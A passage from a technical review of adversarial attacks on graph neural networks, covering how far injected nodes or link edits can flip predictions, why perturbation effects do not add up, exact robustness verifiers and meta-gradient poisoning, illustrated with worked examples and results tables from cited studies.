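| 4 | 4 | 17% | 64% |

Using the highest-scoring node instead of a random one raised success at two hops to 99% on Cora-ML and kept it at 100% on Citeseer. Deeper models let the attack reach further, but it succeeded less often at the furthest distance it could reach. On Cora-ML, success there fell from 92% with two layers to 54% with three and 17% with four.

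The 8% and 6% on Citeseer should be impossible because they lie beyond the hop limit, and Takahashi doesn't explain them. They more likely come from a quirk of the experiment than from a real exception to the limit.

The high success rates in the table also depend on allowing changes of any size. When Takahashi counted only changes of size 1 or less on Cora-ML, attacks from direct neighbours still succeeded more than 90% of the time, but attacks from random nodes two hops away succeeded only about 40% of the time, and attacks from the highest-scoring nodes about 65%. The attack can also set a feature to any value between 0 and 1, but a real paper could not have a fractional value because the real data record only whether a word is present.

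The attacks also flipped predictions for nodes the attacker was not targeting. Takahashi calls these extra flips infections. On Cora-ML, an attack from a direct neighbour of the target caused an average of 11 infections, and one from two hops away caused 22. The medians were 4 and 13.5, so a minority of attacks caused much of the total. More distant attacks cause more infections because the attacker has to make a larger change to flip the target's prediction, and nodes closer to the altered one receive that change less diluted.

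An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed would prefer not to change the predictions of bystander nodes. Takahashi added a penalty to the search that grows whenever another node's original class scores below a different class. The penalty lowered the average number of bystanders affected from 11.3 to 9.3 at one hop, but only from 22.2 to 22.1 at two hops. Every two-hop attack affected at least one bystander, with or without the penalty. Choosing a better node helped more, as the two-hop average was 12 with the highest-scoring node and 23 with the lowest-scoring one. Takahashi tried only one penalty strength and notes that finding a better one needs further study.

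The second early attack limits the size of the change. *Single-Node Attacks for Fooling Graph Neural Networks* (Finkelshtein, Baskin and colleagues, 2020) let the attacker alter at most 1% of one node's features on Cora and Citeseer, which is about 14 words on Cora. The model was a two-layer GCN, and each test node was attacked separately, with a new altered node each time. An accuracy loss of nine points therefore means that about nine targets in a hundred flipped from right to wrong, each under its own attack, not that one altered node flipped 9% of the graph.

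| Features the attacker alters | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 68.5% | 78.5% | 89.1% |
| Random node two hops away | 76.5% | 61.2% | 75.5% | 87.8% |
| Random node within two hops | 71.5% | 47.7% | 74.3% | 85.5% |
| Node chosen using the model's gradients | 64.4% | 37.5% | 68.5% | 53.9% |
| Neighbour with the fewest links | 61.2% | 34.5% | 66.0% | 55.8% |
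| The target itself | 53.4% | 23.4% | 46.3% | 80.1% |

Finkelshtein and colleagues say in their introduction that the average loss is 7 points when the attacking node is random and 35 points when the attacker can choose it. But in their results, the loss averaged over the four datasets is about 9 points for a random node and 23 to 25 for a chosen one. Only the Twitter graph shows a loss of 35.

Choosing the neighbour with the fewest links needs no access to the model, and it did slightly better than using gradients on three of the four datasets. Part of its advantage over choosing a node at random comes from distance, because it always picks a direct neighbour, while many of the random nodes are two hops away. Another part comes from the GCN weights, which are higher for senders with few links.

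The weights may also explain an odd result on Twitter, where altering a neighbour did much more harm than altering the target. Nodes in that graph have about 46 neighbours on average. For a target of degree 46, the GCN gives the target's own numbers a weight of 1/46, or about 0.02. A neighbour of degree 2 gets 1/√(46·2), or about 0.10, which is nearly five times as much. The Twitter results varied between runs, by around ten points for the chosen nodes, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

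Finkelshtein and colleagues repeated the attack on other models, and the results again fit the idea that averaging dilutes distant messages. On Cora, altering a random node two hops away lowered the GCN's accuracy by 4 points, GraphSAGE's by about 2 and an attention model's by about 6. GIN, which sums messages without averaging them, lost almost 16 points. But it was also much less accurate before the attack, at 58%, so its margins may have been narrower and its predictions easier to flip.

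Takahashi could flip almost any target by changing a node two hops away, while Finkelshtein and colleagues lowered accuracy by only 1 to 7 points from that distance. The results differ mainly because of how much the attacker may change the node's features. A node two hops away can usually flip a prediction if the attacker may rewrite its features without limit, but seldom if the attacker may change only a few words.

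Changing links can affect predictions much more than changing features. When Finkelshtein and colleagues let the attacker add or remove one link anywhere in the graph for each target, the GCN's accuracy fell to 29.7% on Cora and 15.3% on PubMed. On Twitter it fell only to 82%, probably because one link makes little difference to a node that already has dozens. An injected node brings new links as well as new features, so we can't use either of these early feature attacks to estimate how often it would flip a prediction, though they do show how quickly the effect of its message weakens with distance.

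### Models without a hop limit

The hop limit holds because each layer combines information only from direct neighbours. Navuluru, Das and colleagues (2026) show in *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* that if each message depends only on its sender and receiver, and each node updates its own numbers separately, then in one layer a node can depend only on the nodes that layer connects it to. To depend on the entire graph after one layer, it must be connected to every node. Some models have such connections, and others break the condition in less obvious ways.

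One of these is normalisation over the whole graph, which some models use to rescale each node's numbers by subtracting the average over all nodes and dividing by their spread. Any new node changes that average, so it changes every output, including those of nodes with no path to it. Wu and colleagues list graph normalisation and batch normalisation among the operations that InkStream cannot handle, because it relies on changes staying local. The effect on each node is usually small. In a graph of 999 nodes where some value averages 0, a new node with a value of 10 raises the average to 0.01, and normalisation then subtracts an extra 0.01 from every node. Once a model is in use, batch normalisation normally uses averages saved during training, which an evasion attack does not change.

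Other models add a hub, often called a virtual node, that links to every real node. Any two nodes are then at most two hops apart, so an injected node can reach the whole graph in two layers. But the hub has to merge messages from every node, and if it averages 10,000 accounts, each gets a weight of about one ten-thousandth. *Short-Range Oversquashing* tested virtual nodes as a remedy for lost signals and found only a modest improvement, with performance still falling as the graph grew. An attacker's message would be merged with all the others at the hub, so it could reach every node and still flip very few predictions.

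Graph transformers remove the hop limit altogether. They adapt the transformer, the design behind large language models, to graphs. In each layer, every node can take information from every other node, whether or not they share a link. The model calculates a score for each pair of nodes from their current numbers and converts the scores into weights:

α_ij = e^(w_ij) / Σ_k e^(w_ik)

Here w_ij is the score that node i gives to node j, α_ij is the resulting weight, and the sum covers all nodes. Each new node adds a term to the sum, which lowers the other nodes' weights a little. More importantly, the new node's weight depends on its features. If 100 existing nodes all have a score of 0, a new node with a score of 0 gets a weight of about 1%, while one with a score of 5 gets about 60%. In a GCN, by contrast, the weights depend only on node degrees.

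Attention of this kind ignores the links, so most graph transformers also give each node a position code, a set of numbers that describes its place in the graph. Graphormer, one such model, uses each node's degree and the length of the shortest path between each pair of nodes. Others use eigenvectors of a matrix built from all the links, or the probabilities that random walks of various lengths end at each node. A new node can change the codes of distant nodes. If ten accounts form a chain, the two at the ends are nine hops apart. Adding a fake account linked to both brings them within two hops of each other and shortens the distances between many other pairs.

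*Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (Foth, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first attacks tailored to graph transformers. Standard attacks follow gradients, but these models use quantities such as path length, which changes in whole steps and has no useful gradient. Foth and colleagues replaced such quantities with smooth approximations that agree with the original model on any real graph. They tested five graph transformers and compared them with message-passing models.

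Their injection experiments used two collections of news stories, one political and one about celebrities. Each story is represented as a tree of retweets, which the model uses to predict whether the story is fake. The attacker adds real users from other trees, without changing their features, as if they had also retweeted the story. Changing 2% of the links halved the accuracy of some models. The trees average 131 nodes in the political collection and 58 in the celebrity collection, so 2% is one to three retweets.

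Foth and colleagues conclude that neither transformers nor the older message-passing models are clearly more robust after ordinary training. In the news experiments, the GCN was considerably more robust than some of the transformers, although one transformer, the Spectral Attention Network, held up surprisingly well. The ranking was different on CLUSTER, a set of artificial graphs in which the model has to assign each node to one of six groups and only one node per group is labelled. When the attacker could edit only a few links, the transformers were consistently more accurate than the message-passing models, but they were also more accurate without an attack. Most edits in the strongest attacks involved the few labelled nodes, on which all the other predictions depend.

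These experiments don't measure how far an injected node's effect spreads to other nodes' predictions. In the news task, the model pools all the nodes in a tree to make a single prediction, so an added user contributes to that prediction directly, even in a GCN. On CLUSTER, the model classifies individual nodes, but the attacker added none. Full attention has no hop limit, so an injected node could change any prediction in the graph. The experiments also don't measure how many it would flip in a large network, partly because the computation for full attention grows with the square of the number of nodes, which confines most graph transformers to small graphs.

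The flexibility that lets a transformer give a fake node a high weight may also let it learn to ignore fake nodes. Foth and colleagues retrained Graphormer, one of the least robust models in their tests, on graphs they attacked during training. It became far more robust to injected users, and clearly more robust than a GCN trained the same way, which hardly improved.

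## Why several changes do not add up, and what exact calculation costs

If a model is known and its weights are fixed, one can easily find the effect of a particular change by making it and running the model again. If the operator retrains the model, the weights change too, and one run is no longer enough. Predicting the effect without running the model is much harder, as is finding the most harmful change among all those an attacker could make.

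An attacker usually has far too many options to try them all. One who adds a single paper with one link to Cora can attach it to any of 2,708 papers. If the new paper's features are fixed, 2,708 runs cover every case. But if the attacker can choose any ten of Cora's 1,433 feature words for the new paper, there are about 10²⁵ possible papers to attach at each place. An attacker who instead edits links between existing papers has about 3.7 million pairs to choose from, which gives about 3.7 million ways to edit one link and nearly 7 trillion ways to edit two.

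The effects of several changes generally don't add up, even in a very small graph, so an attacker can't reliably find the most harmful combination by measuring each change alone and picking the worst ones.

### A three-node example

Three nodes form a path, t–a–b, with features 1, 1 and −1. Each node takes the mean, s, of its own value and its neighbours' values, then splits it into two parts, as a pair of ReLU units would:

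u = max(0, s)  and  w = max(0, −s)

A node's output is the mean of u − 3w over itself and its neighbours, so a negative value counts three times as much as a positive one. The sign of the output determines the class.

The attacker wants to flip t's prediction by linking new nodes, each with feature −1, to a. With k new nodes, a's mean is (1 − k)/(3 + k), while t's mean stays at 1.

| New nodes | Mean at a | u − 3w at a | Output of t | Drop from the previous row |
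|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 | |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| 2 | −0.200 | −0.600 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| 3 | −0.333 | −1.000 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 4 | −0.429 | −1.286 | −0.143 | 0.143 |

The first new node lowers t's output by 0.167. If every new node did the same, the output would be 0.333 after two and 0 after four. The actual output is 0.2 after two, 0 after three and negative after four, so extrapolating from the first drop underestimates the effect. Extrapolating from the second drop overestimates it, predicting a flip after three nodes, when the output is only tied at 0.

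Each new node raises a's degree, so the next one lowers a's mean by less. The successive drops are 0.333, 0.2, 0.133 and 0.095. But once the mean is below zero, any further drop affects t's output three times as much, so the second node lowers t's output almost twice as much as the first, although it lowers a's mean less. Without the activation function, t's output would drop by 0.167, 0.1, 0.067 and 0.048. These drops are still unequal, so changes can fail to add up even in a linear model.

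Two additions that each lower a score can also raise it when made together. Suppose a model sums the values of a node's neighbours and scores one class by the absolute value of the total. If the neighbours add up to 3, the score is 3. Adding a neighbour with value −4 lowers the score to 1, and adding one with value −5 instead lowers it to 2. Adding both makes the total −6 and raises the score to 6.

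The same thing happens in trained models. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *EvA*, measured the attacker's loss, which an attack tries to raise, before and after edge edits. They found many pairs in which each edit alone lowered the loss but the two together raised it, so an attacker who tested the edits separately would have rejected both.

### Why gradients mislead

Most attacks on links use gradients to avoid trying every option. The attacker treats each entry of the adjacency matrix A as a continuous number between 0 and 1, and calculates how fast the loss would change if that entry changed slightly. A single backward pass through the model gives this rate for every possible link. But a real link is either absent or present, so adding one changes the entry from 0 to 1, and the rate at 0 may not hold for a change that large.

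In the three-node example, suppose the first new node's link to a had strength ε instead of 1. The mean at a would be (1 − ε)/(3 + ε), and as ε rose from 0, t's output would initially fall by 0.222 per unit of strength. Adding the full link lowers the output by only 0.167, so an estimate from this gradient has the right sign but overstates the effect by a third.

The gradient can also get the direction of the change wrong. In the model that scores a class by u + w, suppose a node's neighbours have values that add up to 3, and a new neighbour with value −7 is added through a link of strength ε. The score is then |3 − 7ε|, which falls to 0 when ε is 3/7 and then rises to 4 at full strength. An attacker who added the link because the gradient predicted a lower score would raise it from 3 to 4. Akhondzadeh and colleagues show a similar case in a trained model, where the gradient predicted a lower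 loss but flipping the link raised it. For the same reason, *Adversarial Attacks on Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) warns that a gradient-guided flip may fail to increase the attacker's objective.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, tried to reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several link strengths between 0 and 1. With the model's weights fixed, the exact average over the whole interval equals the true effect of adding the link, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. So for a single link, running the model once with the link in place would give the same answer. Their method is useful because it can evaluate a batch of links together.

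However, batching brings back the original problem, because two links that share a node in a two-layer model alter each other's gradients. Liu and colleagues accept this error because links in a batch rarely share a node in a large graph. They also use the ordinary gradient to shortlist links to examine, so they miss any harmful link whose gradient is misleadingly small at the start.

An attacker who can't see the real model also has to deal with randomness in the surrogate model trained to stand in for it. Liu and colleagues trained a surrogate 500 times from different random starting weights and recorded the gradients for two links. The gradients averaged about 0.004 and 0.007, and attacking the link with the higher average did more damage. But the two ranges overlapped, so an attacker who trained only one surrogate could have ranked the links in the wrong order.

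EvA, an attack by Akhondzadeh and colleagues, searches without gradients for edits that lower accuracy. It starts with random sets of edits and runs the model on each. It keeps the sets that lower accuracy most, combines parts of two good sets to make new ones, replaces a few edits at random, and repeats. Because it tests whole sets, it accounts for any interactions between the edits. On average, it lowered accuracy by about 11% more than the best earlier attack.

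Not all of that gain comes from handling interactions. EvA optimises accuracy directly, while gradient attacks need a smooth substitute for it, and Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that the objective made a difference. They don't think it explains the whole gap, because EvA did well even with a substitute similar to the one the best gradient attack uses. Extra computing time kept improving EvA but barely helped the gradient attack, which they take as a sign that it was stuck at a poor solution.

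EvA's results are only a lower bound on the damage an attacker could do. EvA can find a harmful set of edits, but if it finds none, one may still exist.

### Choosing one change at a time

Nettack and many other attacks are greedy. They apply the single most harmful change, then search the altered graph for the next one. Recalculating after each change avoids adding up effects that were measured separately. But a greedy attack misses a change that is useful only in combination with a later one.

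For example, suppose a node has four neighbours with values 7, 6, 4 and −7. The model's score for "fraudulent" is the absolute value of their sum, and its score for "genuine" is always 0.5. The sum is 10, so the model predicts "fraudulent". The attacker may delete two links and needs a sum between −0.5 and 0.5 to change the prediction.

| Links deleted | Remaining total | Score for "fraudulent" |
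|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 7, then 4 (greedy choice) | −1 | 1 |
| 6 and 4 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting the link to 7 is the best single change, but it makes success impossible. The solution is to delete the links to 6 and 4, so that 7 and −7 cancel.

Greedy choice seems to cost attackers much less on real graphs. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, measured what happened when they linked one Cora paper to other papers, drawn from a shortlist of likely candidates. The two most harmful links each lowered the probability of the correct class by about 32 percentage points when added alone. Together they lowered it by 45 points instead of 64. Adding the third most harmful link brought the loss to 47 points, about half of the 96 that the separate effects would suggest. (Part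 of the shortfall is unavoidable because a probability can't fall below zero.)

A greedy attack would still have found the best set in this example, since the best pair contained the best single link and the best three contained the best pair. The order changed only further down the list, where one link did less harm than another on its own but marginally more when combined with the top two.

Fang and colleagues then compared a greedy attack with one that kept the ten best combinations at each step. The attacker could add as many links to a target as the target already had. Against a GCN, keeping ten combinations raised the success rate from 93.6% to 96.8% on Cora, from 93.4% to 95.3% on Citeseer and from 98.0% to 98.4% on Pubmed. The second attack also considered twice as many candidate links, so keeping more combinations may account for only part of these small gains.

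These tests may make greedy attacks look more effective than they are, because every added link went to the same target and pushed its prediction in roughly the same direction. Interactions between edits could matter more when an attacker tries to flip many nodes with one set of edits, because the targets may need conflicting links.

### Finding the worst case is NP-complete

A search can guarantee that it has found the worst set of changes only by ruling out all the others, and no known method can always do that quickly. In *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025) prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether an attacker with a given budget, who may change only links on a given list, can flip the model's prediction for a given node. One run of the model is enough to check whether a proposed set of changes works.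 But a method that always found a set that works quickly, whenever one exists, could also be used to quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check, so such a method exists only if P = NP.

The proof uses a puzzle called subset-sum: given some positive whole numbers and a target T, do any of the numbers add up to exactly T? The greedy example above is an instance of it, with the numbers 7, 6 and 4 and a target of 7. To turn the puzzle into an attack, Lu and colleagues give a node one neighbour for each number and one more with value −T. They use a two-layer model that works as in the example:

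score of class 1 = 0.5

score of class 2 = max(0, total) + max(0, −total) = |total|

The attacker may delete any of the links but not all of them, because the budget is one less than the number of links. Since every value is a whole number, class 2 scores below 0.5 only if the total is zero, which means the remaining numbers add up to T. The attacker can therefore change the node's predicted class exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

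The same model works for every such puzzle, and only the graph changes. A similar construction covers mean aggregation. For max aggregation, Lu and colleagues have to build a different model for each puzzle, so that part of the proof leaves open whether the problem is hard for any single model.

The theorem concerns the hardest possible cases and shows little about a typical graph. Subset-sum is hard only when the numbers can have many digits, and a standard technique solves it quickly when they are small. Cora's features are all 0 or 1, so this proof doesn't show that its papers are hard to attack or to protect. The difficulty also depends on the budget. A computer can check all 4,950 ways to choose two links out of 100, but there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten.

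The proof also covers only changes to links between existing nodes. It doesn't directly apply to an attacker who can inject a node with any features, and that freedom can make the problem easier. In the greedy example, adding one neighbour with value −10 would bring the total to zero.

### How exact verifiers work

In principle, an exact verifier either finds an allowed set of changes that flips the prediction or proves that none exists. Approximate verifiers are faster but may finish without an answer, and methods based on random sampling or voting give weaker guarantees.

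Exact verifiers start by calculating a lower and an upper bound for every number in the model, layer by layer, over all the changes the attacker could make. With the values 7, 6, 4 and −7 and one deletion allowed, the total is at least 3 (after deleting the 7) and at most 17 (after deleting the −7). The score for "fraudulent" is therefore at least 3, above the 0.5 for "genuine". This proves, without trying each deletion, that no single one can change the node's prediction.

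With two deletions, the total lies between −3 and 17. That puts u between 0 and 17 and w between 0 and 3, so the score lies between 0 and 20. The lower bound is now below 0.5, so the verifier has to search further. The upper bound is also too high. The true maximum is 17 because u and w can never both be above zero, a connection that is lost when their bounds are calculated separately.

The losses build up from layer to layer. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, measured the average gap between the lower and upper bounds in three-layer models when the attacker could delete a single link:

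| Graph and aggregation | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, mean | 0.42 | 4.17 | 41.6 |
| Cora, sum | 0.58 | 7.46 | 91.9 |
| Yelp, mean | 0.09 | 0.38 | 12.5 |
| Yelp, sum | 1.80 | 28.8 | 712 |

On Cora, each extra layer makes the gap about ten times wider. By the third layer, the bounds are often too loose to give an answer on their own, so the verifier has to examine combinations of links.

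**Mixed-integer programming.** Hojny, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening*, write the whole model as a set of inequalities and ask a general-purpose solver for the smallest margin the attacker can achieve. Each link that could change gets a variable A, which must be 0 or 1. If x is the sender's value and lies between the bounds lb and ub, the message z along that link must satisfy:

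lb·A ≤ z ≤ ub·A

x − ub·(1 − A) ≤ z ≤ x − lb·(1 − A)

When A is 0, the first line forces z to be 0. When A is 1, the second line forces z to equal x. Similar inequalities describe each ReLU, with another variable that is 0 when the ReLU's input is negative and 1 when it is positive.

The solver first lets these variables take fractional values, which makes the problem much easier. Fractional links mislead gradient attacks, but here they only give the attacker extra options, so if the margin stays positive, no real attack can succeed. Otherwise the solver picks a variable, sets it to 0 in one copy of the problem and 1 in another, and repeats the process on both. It stops when it finds a real attack or has ruled out every branch. Tighter bounds exclude more of the impossible fractional attacks, so the solver can often rule out a branch sooner.

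**Incremental constraint solving.** Liu and colleagues also use a general-purpose solver, but their tool, GNNev, gives it the model one layer at a time, starting from the last. At first the solver has only the final layer, which combines the target's numbers with its neighbours', and these can take any values within their bounds. If no such values flip the prediction, the node is safe and GNNev can stop. Otherwise, it adds the preceding layer and tries again. This saves work because each earlier layer brings in many more nodes. GNNev was also the first exact verifier to handle mean and max aggregation, and it can allow changes to links and features together.

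**Search with a partial solver.** Lu and colleagues replaced the general-purpose solver with a simpler search called RobLight. It runs the model on the current graph to check whether the prediction has already flipped, then calculates bounds to check whether a flip is impossible. If neither test gives an answer, it picks an undecided link near the target and searches both possibilities, starting with the link changed. In the example with two deletions allowed, it might delete the link to 6, get a score of 4 with inconclusive bounds, then delete the link to 4 and find the flip.

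In the worst case, each undecided link doubles the size of the search, but in practice the search can skip most of the possibilities. On Cora with sum aggregation, the average number of steps for a node with F changeable links grew roughly as 2^(0.29F). For 40 links, that is a few thousand steps instead of about two trillion. RobLight also stores intermediate results and recalculates only the nodes that a decision affects. On the Cora cases that every version of the program could solve, these and other shortcuts cut the average time from 5.1 seconds to 0.002 seconds.

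### How far exact verification reaches

Together, the three studies tested two-, three- and four-layer models on all 2,708 papers in Cora. The results below are for models with sum aggregation and 32 numbers per node in the hidden layers, with at most ten link deletions. The four-layer results combine separate tests that allowed up to 1, 2, 5 or 10 deletions. SCIP-MPNN is the tool by Hojny and colleagues.

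| Verifier | Layers | Time limit per case | Cases solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCIP-MPNN | 2 | 30 minutes | 100% | 0.1 s |
| GNNev | 3 | 5 minutes | 100% | 8.1 s |
| SCIP-MPNN | 4 | 5 minutes | 82% | 54 s |
| GNNev | 4 | 5 minutes | 69% | 27 s |
| RobLight | 4 | 5 minutes | 99.8% | 0.4 s |

The four-layer averages count only the cases each tool solved, so they understate how much slower SCIP-MPNN and GNNev were. In all of these tests, the tools checked whether one particular wrong class could overtake the predicted one. RobLight did just as well when checking whether any wrong class could, solving at least 99.8% of the Cora cases with sum, mean or max aggregation. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that RobLight is faster than GNNev, but point out that, unlike tools built on mixed-integer programming, it can't produce a proof for a separate program to check.

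RobLight is fast enough to calculate exactly how many deletions a prediction can withstand. In the four-layer model with sum aggregation, the predictions for 580 of the 2,708 Cora papers (21%) could each be flipped by one well-chosen deletion. Another 664 needed between two and eight deletions. Lu and colleagues classify 1,447 as robust, and the calculation timed out for the remaining 17.

Much of these tools' speed on an NP-complete problem comes from how the researchers set up the tests. They treated citations as one-way links, so a Cora paper receives messages from only two others on average, and most receptive fields are small. A paper that receives no messages has no links to delete and automatically counts as robust. Treating citations as two-way links, as Kipf and Welling do, would make the receptive fields larger. Liu and colleagues also tested two larger fraud-detection graphs, Amazon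 with 11,944 nodes and Yelp with 45,954, but from each they chose 1,000 nodes with at most 200 others within three hops.

The tools struggle when more of the graph can affect the answer, even if the graph is tiny. ENZYMES is a collection of 600 graphs that average 33 nodes and 124 links, and the model classifies each graph as a whole, so every node matters. The number that GNNev solved within five minutes depended on how many links the attacker could delete:

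| Deletions allowed | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs solved out of 600 | 600 | 495 | 152 | 210 | 544 |

The middle budgets were the hardest. With one or two deletions, there are few combinations to rule out, and with 50, there is nearly always an attack that is easy to find. With five, the verifier often has to search a huge number of combinations to prove that none works.

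Adding links makes the problem harder still. A graph of 33 nodes has 528 pairs that an attacker could connect or disconnect. When Hojny and colleagues allowed both additions and deletions on ENZYMES, their best method left about 10% of cases unsolved after two hours in the hardest setting. For node classification on Cora and CiteSeer, they allowed only deletions, because an added link can bring any node in the graph into the target's receptive field. Liu and colleagues tested additions on large graphs, but only from a short list containing one randomly chosen missing link per node. They solved every case on Cora, Amazon and Yelp, but warn that a longer list would slow the verifier considerably.

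Whether a calculation is exact also depends on the solver's arithmetic. Hojny and colleagues found that one commercial solver sometimes reported that a problem had no solution when another solver had found one. After they adjusted the inequalities to avoid this bug, the solver often returned solutions that violated the constraints by more than the permitted rounding error. They left out every case with inconsistent results, which removed 291 of 1,880 cases in one set of tests on MUTAG, a collection of molecules.

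None of the three tools implements GCN weights, which carry a change one hop further. Hojny and colleagues note that for a two-layer GCN they would have to include nodes three hops from the target, while their own model needs only two hops.

Verifying a model against changes to features instead of links is a different problem, which Lu and colleagues describe as close to checking an ordinary neural network. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) tests models of electricity grids against small changes in the numbers attached to nodes and links. Allowing changes to the links' numbers as well as the nodes' lowered the share of outputs it could verify by at most 0.2%. But every link stays in place, so the result doesn't show the effect of adding or removing one.

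None of the three link verifiers has been tested on injected nodes, and all assume a fixed set of nodes. In principle, GNNev could represent an injection by starting with an unlinked spare node and letting the solver choose its features and links. If the spare node only sends messages, this adds one possible link per existing node, about as many as Liu and colleagues tested. If links run both ways, the spare node can also pass on messages from any node it connects to. With two or more layers, every node in the graph could then influence the target, and the verifier would lose the small receptive fields that make its calculations feasible.

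## What happens when the model is retrained on the changed graph

While the weights stay fixed, an injected node can change only the predictions within a few hops of it. If the operator retrains the model on the changed graph, the node can affect predictions anywhere in the graph, because it influences the weights and the model uses the same weights for every node.

### Why the hop limit disappears

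Training adjusts the weights to reduce the training loss, which measures how badly the model's outputs for the labelled nodes fit their labels. An injected node that changes the output for even one labelled node changes this loss, so training usually ends with different weights. The model applies these weights to every node, including those with no path to the injected one.

Suppose each account has one feature. The model takes the mean of an account's own feature and its friends' features, and classifies the account as genuine if the mean is above a threshold. Moderators have labelled two accounts, both without friends. Account p, with feature 1, is genuine, and account q, with feature −1, is fraudulent. Training puts the threshold halfway between their means, at 0. An unlabelled account z has a mean of 0.2, so the model classifies it as genuine.

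An attacker registers an account with feature 1 and befriends q. This raises q's mean to 0, and retraining moves the threshold to 0.5. The model now classifies z as fraudulent, although nothing near z has changed. It still classifies both labelled accounts correctly, so the operator would see no errors on the training data. Deleting the fake account afterwards wouldn't help z until the operator retrained the model again.

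The exception is an unlabelled injected node with no labelled node within L hops, where L is the number of layers in the model, or within L + 1 hops if the model uses GCN weights. Such a node leaves the training loss unchanged, so it can change only nearby predictions, as in an evasion attack.

In a two-layer model that takes sums or means, a link does not affect the training loss if both its ends are unlabelled and neither has a labelled neighbour. *SLAPS* (Fatemi, El Asri and Kazemi, 2021) reports how common such links are in the standard citation networks. They make up 48.8% of the links in Cora, 65.2% in Citeseer and 91.6% in Pubmed, where only 60 of the 19,717 papers have labels in the usual set-up. The shares are lower for a GCN, because its degree weights extend a link's effect by one hop.

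The exception also depends on how the operator trains the model. Many operators stop training when the error on a separate validation set stops falling, so a change near a validation node could alter the weights by changing when training stops. If the injected node has its own label, it adds a term to the training loss, however far it is from the other labelled nodes.

### Choosing a change that does harm after training

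An attacker who poisons a graph has to anticipate how training will respond to the change. This gives a problem with two levels:

choose Ĝ to maximise harm( θ*, Ĝ )

where θ* = the weights θ that minimise training loss( θ, Ĝ )

The changed graph Ĝ must stay within the attacker's budget. To score a candidate Ĝ exactly, the attacker has to train a model on it. Cora-ML has 2,810 nodes, so the attacker could add or delete a link between any of about 3.9 million pairs of nodes. If each training run took one second, testing every single-link change would take about 46 days.

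Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, avoided most of these runs by differentiating through training. Training by gradient descent repeats one small step, where α is the step size and A is the adjacency matrix:

θ_(t+1) = θ_t − α · ∇_θ training loss( θ_t, A )

Every step depends on A, so the final weights θ_T do too. The chain rule then gives the effect of a small change in a link on the harm H after training:

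dH/dA = ∂H/∂A + ∂H/∂θ_T · dθ_T/dA

Here ∂H/∂A is the link's direct effect on the messages, with the weights held fixed. The product is the link's effect through the weights, which the program computes by differentiating through all the training steps (100 in these experiments). The result is called a meta-gradient.

In the threshold example, suppose the fake account's link to q has strength ε instead of 1. Then q's mean is (−1 + ε)/(1 + ε), and as ε rises from 0, the threshold initially rises at a rate of 1 and the gap between z's mean and the threshold shrinks at the same rate. If the threshold were held fixed, the gradient for z would be 0, and an attacker using it would never consider this link. The meta-gradient has the right sign but predicts a threshold shift of 1, while adding the full link shifts it by only 0.5. This kind of error is usual when a gradient is used to estimate the effect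 of adding a whole link.

The attack changes one link at a time. It trains a surrogate, a two-layer GCN without ReLU, and calculates the meta-gradient for every pair of nodes. It then adds or deletes the link whose change has the highest estimated harm, and retrains the surrogate from new random weights before the next change. The attack must not isolate a node or noticeably alter the degree distribution.

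The attacker must also measure harm without knowing the true labels of the unlabelled nodes. The most successful version of Zügner and Günnemann's attack predicts those labels with a model trained on the original graph, then changes the graph to try to make the retrained model predict different ones.

The table gives the error rates of a GCN retrained on each poisoned graph, after the attacker had changed a number of links equal to 5% of the original total:

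| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6% | 28.5% |
| Gradient that ignores the effect on the weights | 17.2% | 28.3% |
| Random changes guided by the true labels | 18.0% | 28.9% |
| Meta-gradient | 24.5% | 34.6% |

The random attack deletes links within a class and inserts links between classes. It did little harm even though it used every node's true label, so mixing the classes doesn't by itself explain the meta-gradient's success. On Citeseer, the poisoned GCN did worse than a simple model that ignored the links.

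These results are for an attacker who sees the whole graph. Zügner and Günnemann also planned an attack on a subgraph with 30% of the nodes and then made the same changes in the full graph. With 10% of links changed, the GCN's error rose to 21.2% on Cora-ML but only from 28.5% to 28.7% on Citeseer.

One experiment tested whether the harm came from the changed messages or the changed weights by combining graphs and weights from before and after an attack that changed 25% of Cora-ML's links. The original weights were 85% accurate on the original graph and 83% accurate on the poisoned one. The weights trained on the poisoned graph were only 52% accurate on the original graph. So nearly all the damage was in the weights, and restoring the links without retraining would have left most of it in place.

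The attacker had chosen these links to disrupt training, so this doesn't mean that a model with fixed weights can withstand changes to 25% of its links. In *Revisiting Graph Adversarial Attack and Defense from a Data Distribution Perspective*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that 251 of the same attack's 253 changes on Cora involved at least one training node, with 10% of nodes in the training set. About 19% would have if the attack had picked pairs at random. *Dealing with the Unevenness* (2024) also found that the attack's changes are unevenly spread over the graph.

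Which links the attack changes depends on how many nodes have labels. When half of Cora's nodes were in the training set, the attack spread its changes almost evenly. When 90% were, it changed links between two test nodes more often than other links. Changing 10% of links lowered accuracy by 12 points with the smallest training set, by 4 with half the nodes in the training set, and by 14 with the largest.

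Li and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the neighbourhoods the model learns from and those it is tested on. An attacker with a small budget can distort a large share of the training nodes' neighbourhoods if there are few training nodes. When there are few test nodes, the attacker can distort their neighbourhoods instead, which is closer to an evasion attack.

### Poisoning with injected nodes

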